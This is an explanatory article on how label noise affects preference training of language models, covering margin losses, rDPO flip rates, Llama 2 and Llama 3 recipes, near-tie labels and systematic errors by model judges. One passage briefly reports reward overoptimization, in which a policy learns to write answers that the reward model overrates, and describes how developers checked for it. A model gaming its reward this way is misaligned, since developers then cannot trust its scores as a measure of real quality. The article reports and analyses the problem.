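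A margin is related to a noise model, but it doesn't allow for the possibility that the annotator chose the wrong answer. A mistaken label marked "significantly better" still gets the largest margin. Suppose a reward model already favors the better answer by 2 points. With no margin, a correct label gets a gradient weight of 0.12 and a reversed label gets 0.88. A margin of 3 raises these to 0.73 and 0.99. Like rDPO, the margin increases the weight of every label and reduces the relative advantage of reversed labels.

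Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3, whose largest model has 405 billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the margin's benefit diminished as the data grew. One plausible reason is that a model can infer the strength of preferences from a large dataset without the margin, since the better answer wins more consistently among similar pairs when the preference is strong. The same reasoning would apply to anything else that a model can infer from many labels, including which labels are random mistakes. But the mix of data had also changed. In Llama 2's later batches, far more of the pairs were near-ties, for which the margin was zero, so the margin affected a smaller share of the pairs. The Llama 3 team then filtered out pairs with similar answers.

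The decision is evidence that a small gain from a modified loss can fade with scale, and it comes from much larger models than the noise-aware papers used. It isn't direct evidence about flip rates. If a published recipe has no flip rate, we also can't conclude that the developers tried one and found it useless, because such reports describe what a team adopted and may leave out much of what it tested.

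Both recipes include other protections against wrong labels. Llama 2's developers trained their reward models for only one pass over the data, because longer training had led to overfitting. Their accuracy generally kept improving with more data and larger models, and had not leveled off by the last batch. For Llama 3's tool-use data, annotators who saw major problems in both answers could edit one instead of choosing between them. The model could then learn from a real improvement, which no change to the loss can provide.

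### How fresh answers and model judges change the errors

Scaling up also changes the labels. Developers of large models often collect new comparisons between answers from the current policy. As Llama 2 improved, its answers became more alike in quality, and annotators found it harder to choose between them. Over 14 batches of data, the share of comparisons marked "negligibly better or unsure" rose sharply, while the share marked "significantly better" fell.

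These extra near-ties raise the overall disagreement between annotators. A developer who estimates the flip rate from that disagreement will set it too high, and rDPO will overcorrect on the clear-cut pairs.

Labeling new answers also exposes a reward model's mistakes. If the policy has learned to write answers that the reward model overrates, those answers appear in the next batch, and annotators can rate them lower. Llama 2's developers checked for overoptimization by scoring their policies with a second, more general reward model trained on public data. The two models' scores didn't diverge, and the developers suspected that the repeated updates had helped. But new labels can't correct mistakes that the annotators themselves make.

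A strong model used as a judge probably makes fewer slips than a person because it doesn't get tired, but it is likely to repeat the same mistake on every similar pair. Suppose a judge always prefers the wrong answer on 5% of the kinds of comparison in a dataset and errs at random one time in ten on the rest. A single label is then wrong 14.5% of the time. With 11 labels for each kind of comparison, the majority is wrong for 5.03% of the kinds, and nearly all of those are the ones the judge consistently gets wrong. As labels become cheaper and more plentiful, the random errors that a flip rate describes matter less, but the systematic errors remain.

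Some recent datasets label pairs without having a judge compare the answers. The Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 data that Lambert describes pair a large model's answers with a small model's, so near-ties are probably rare except on easy prompts that both models answer well. But every label favors the large model's style along with its better content, so a policy can't learn from the labels which of the two matters. Modeling a flip rate or adding more pairs of the same kind wouldn't solve this problem.

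Llama 3's developers ran into a systematic error of this sort when they filtered code examples for fine-tuning, the stage before preference training. Earlier versions of Llama 3 graded each example for correctness and style, and the developers kept only those with full marks. Benchmark performance initially fell, mainly because the filter removed too many challenging prompts. To fix this, the developers revised the answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed.
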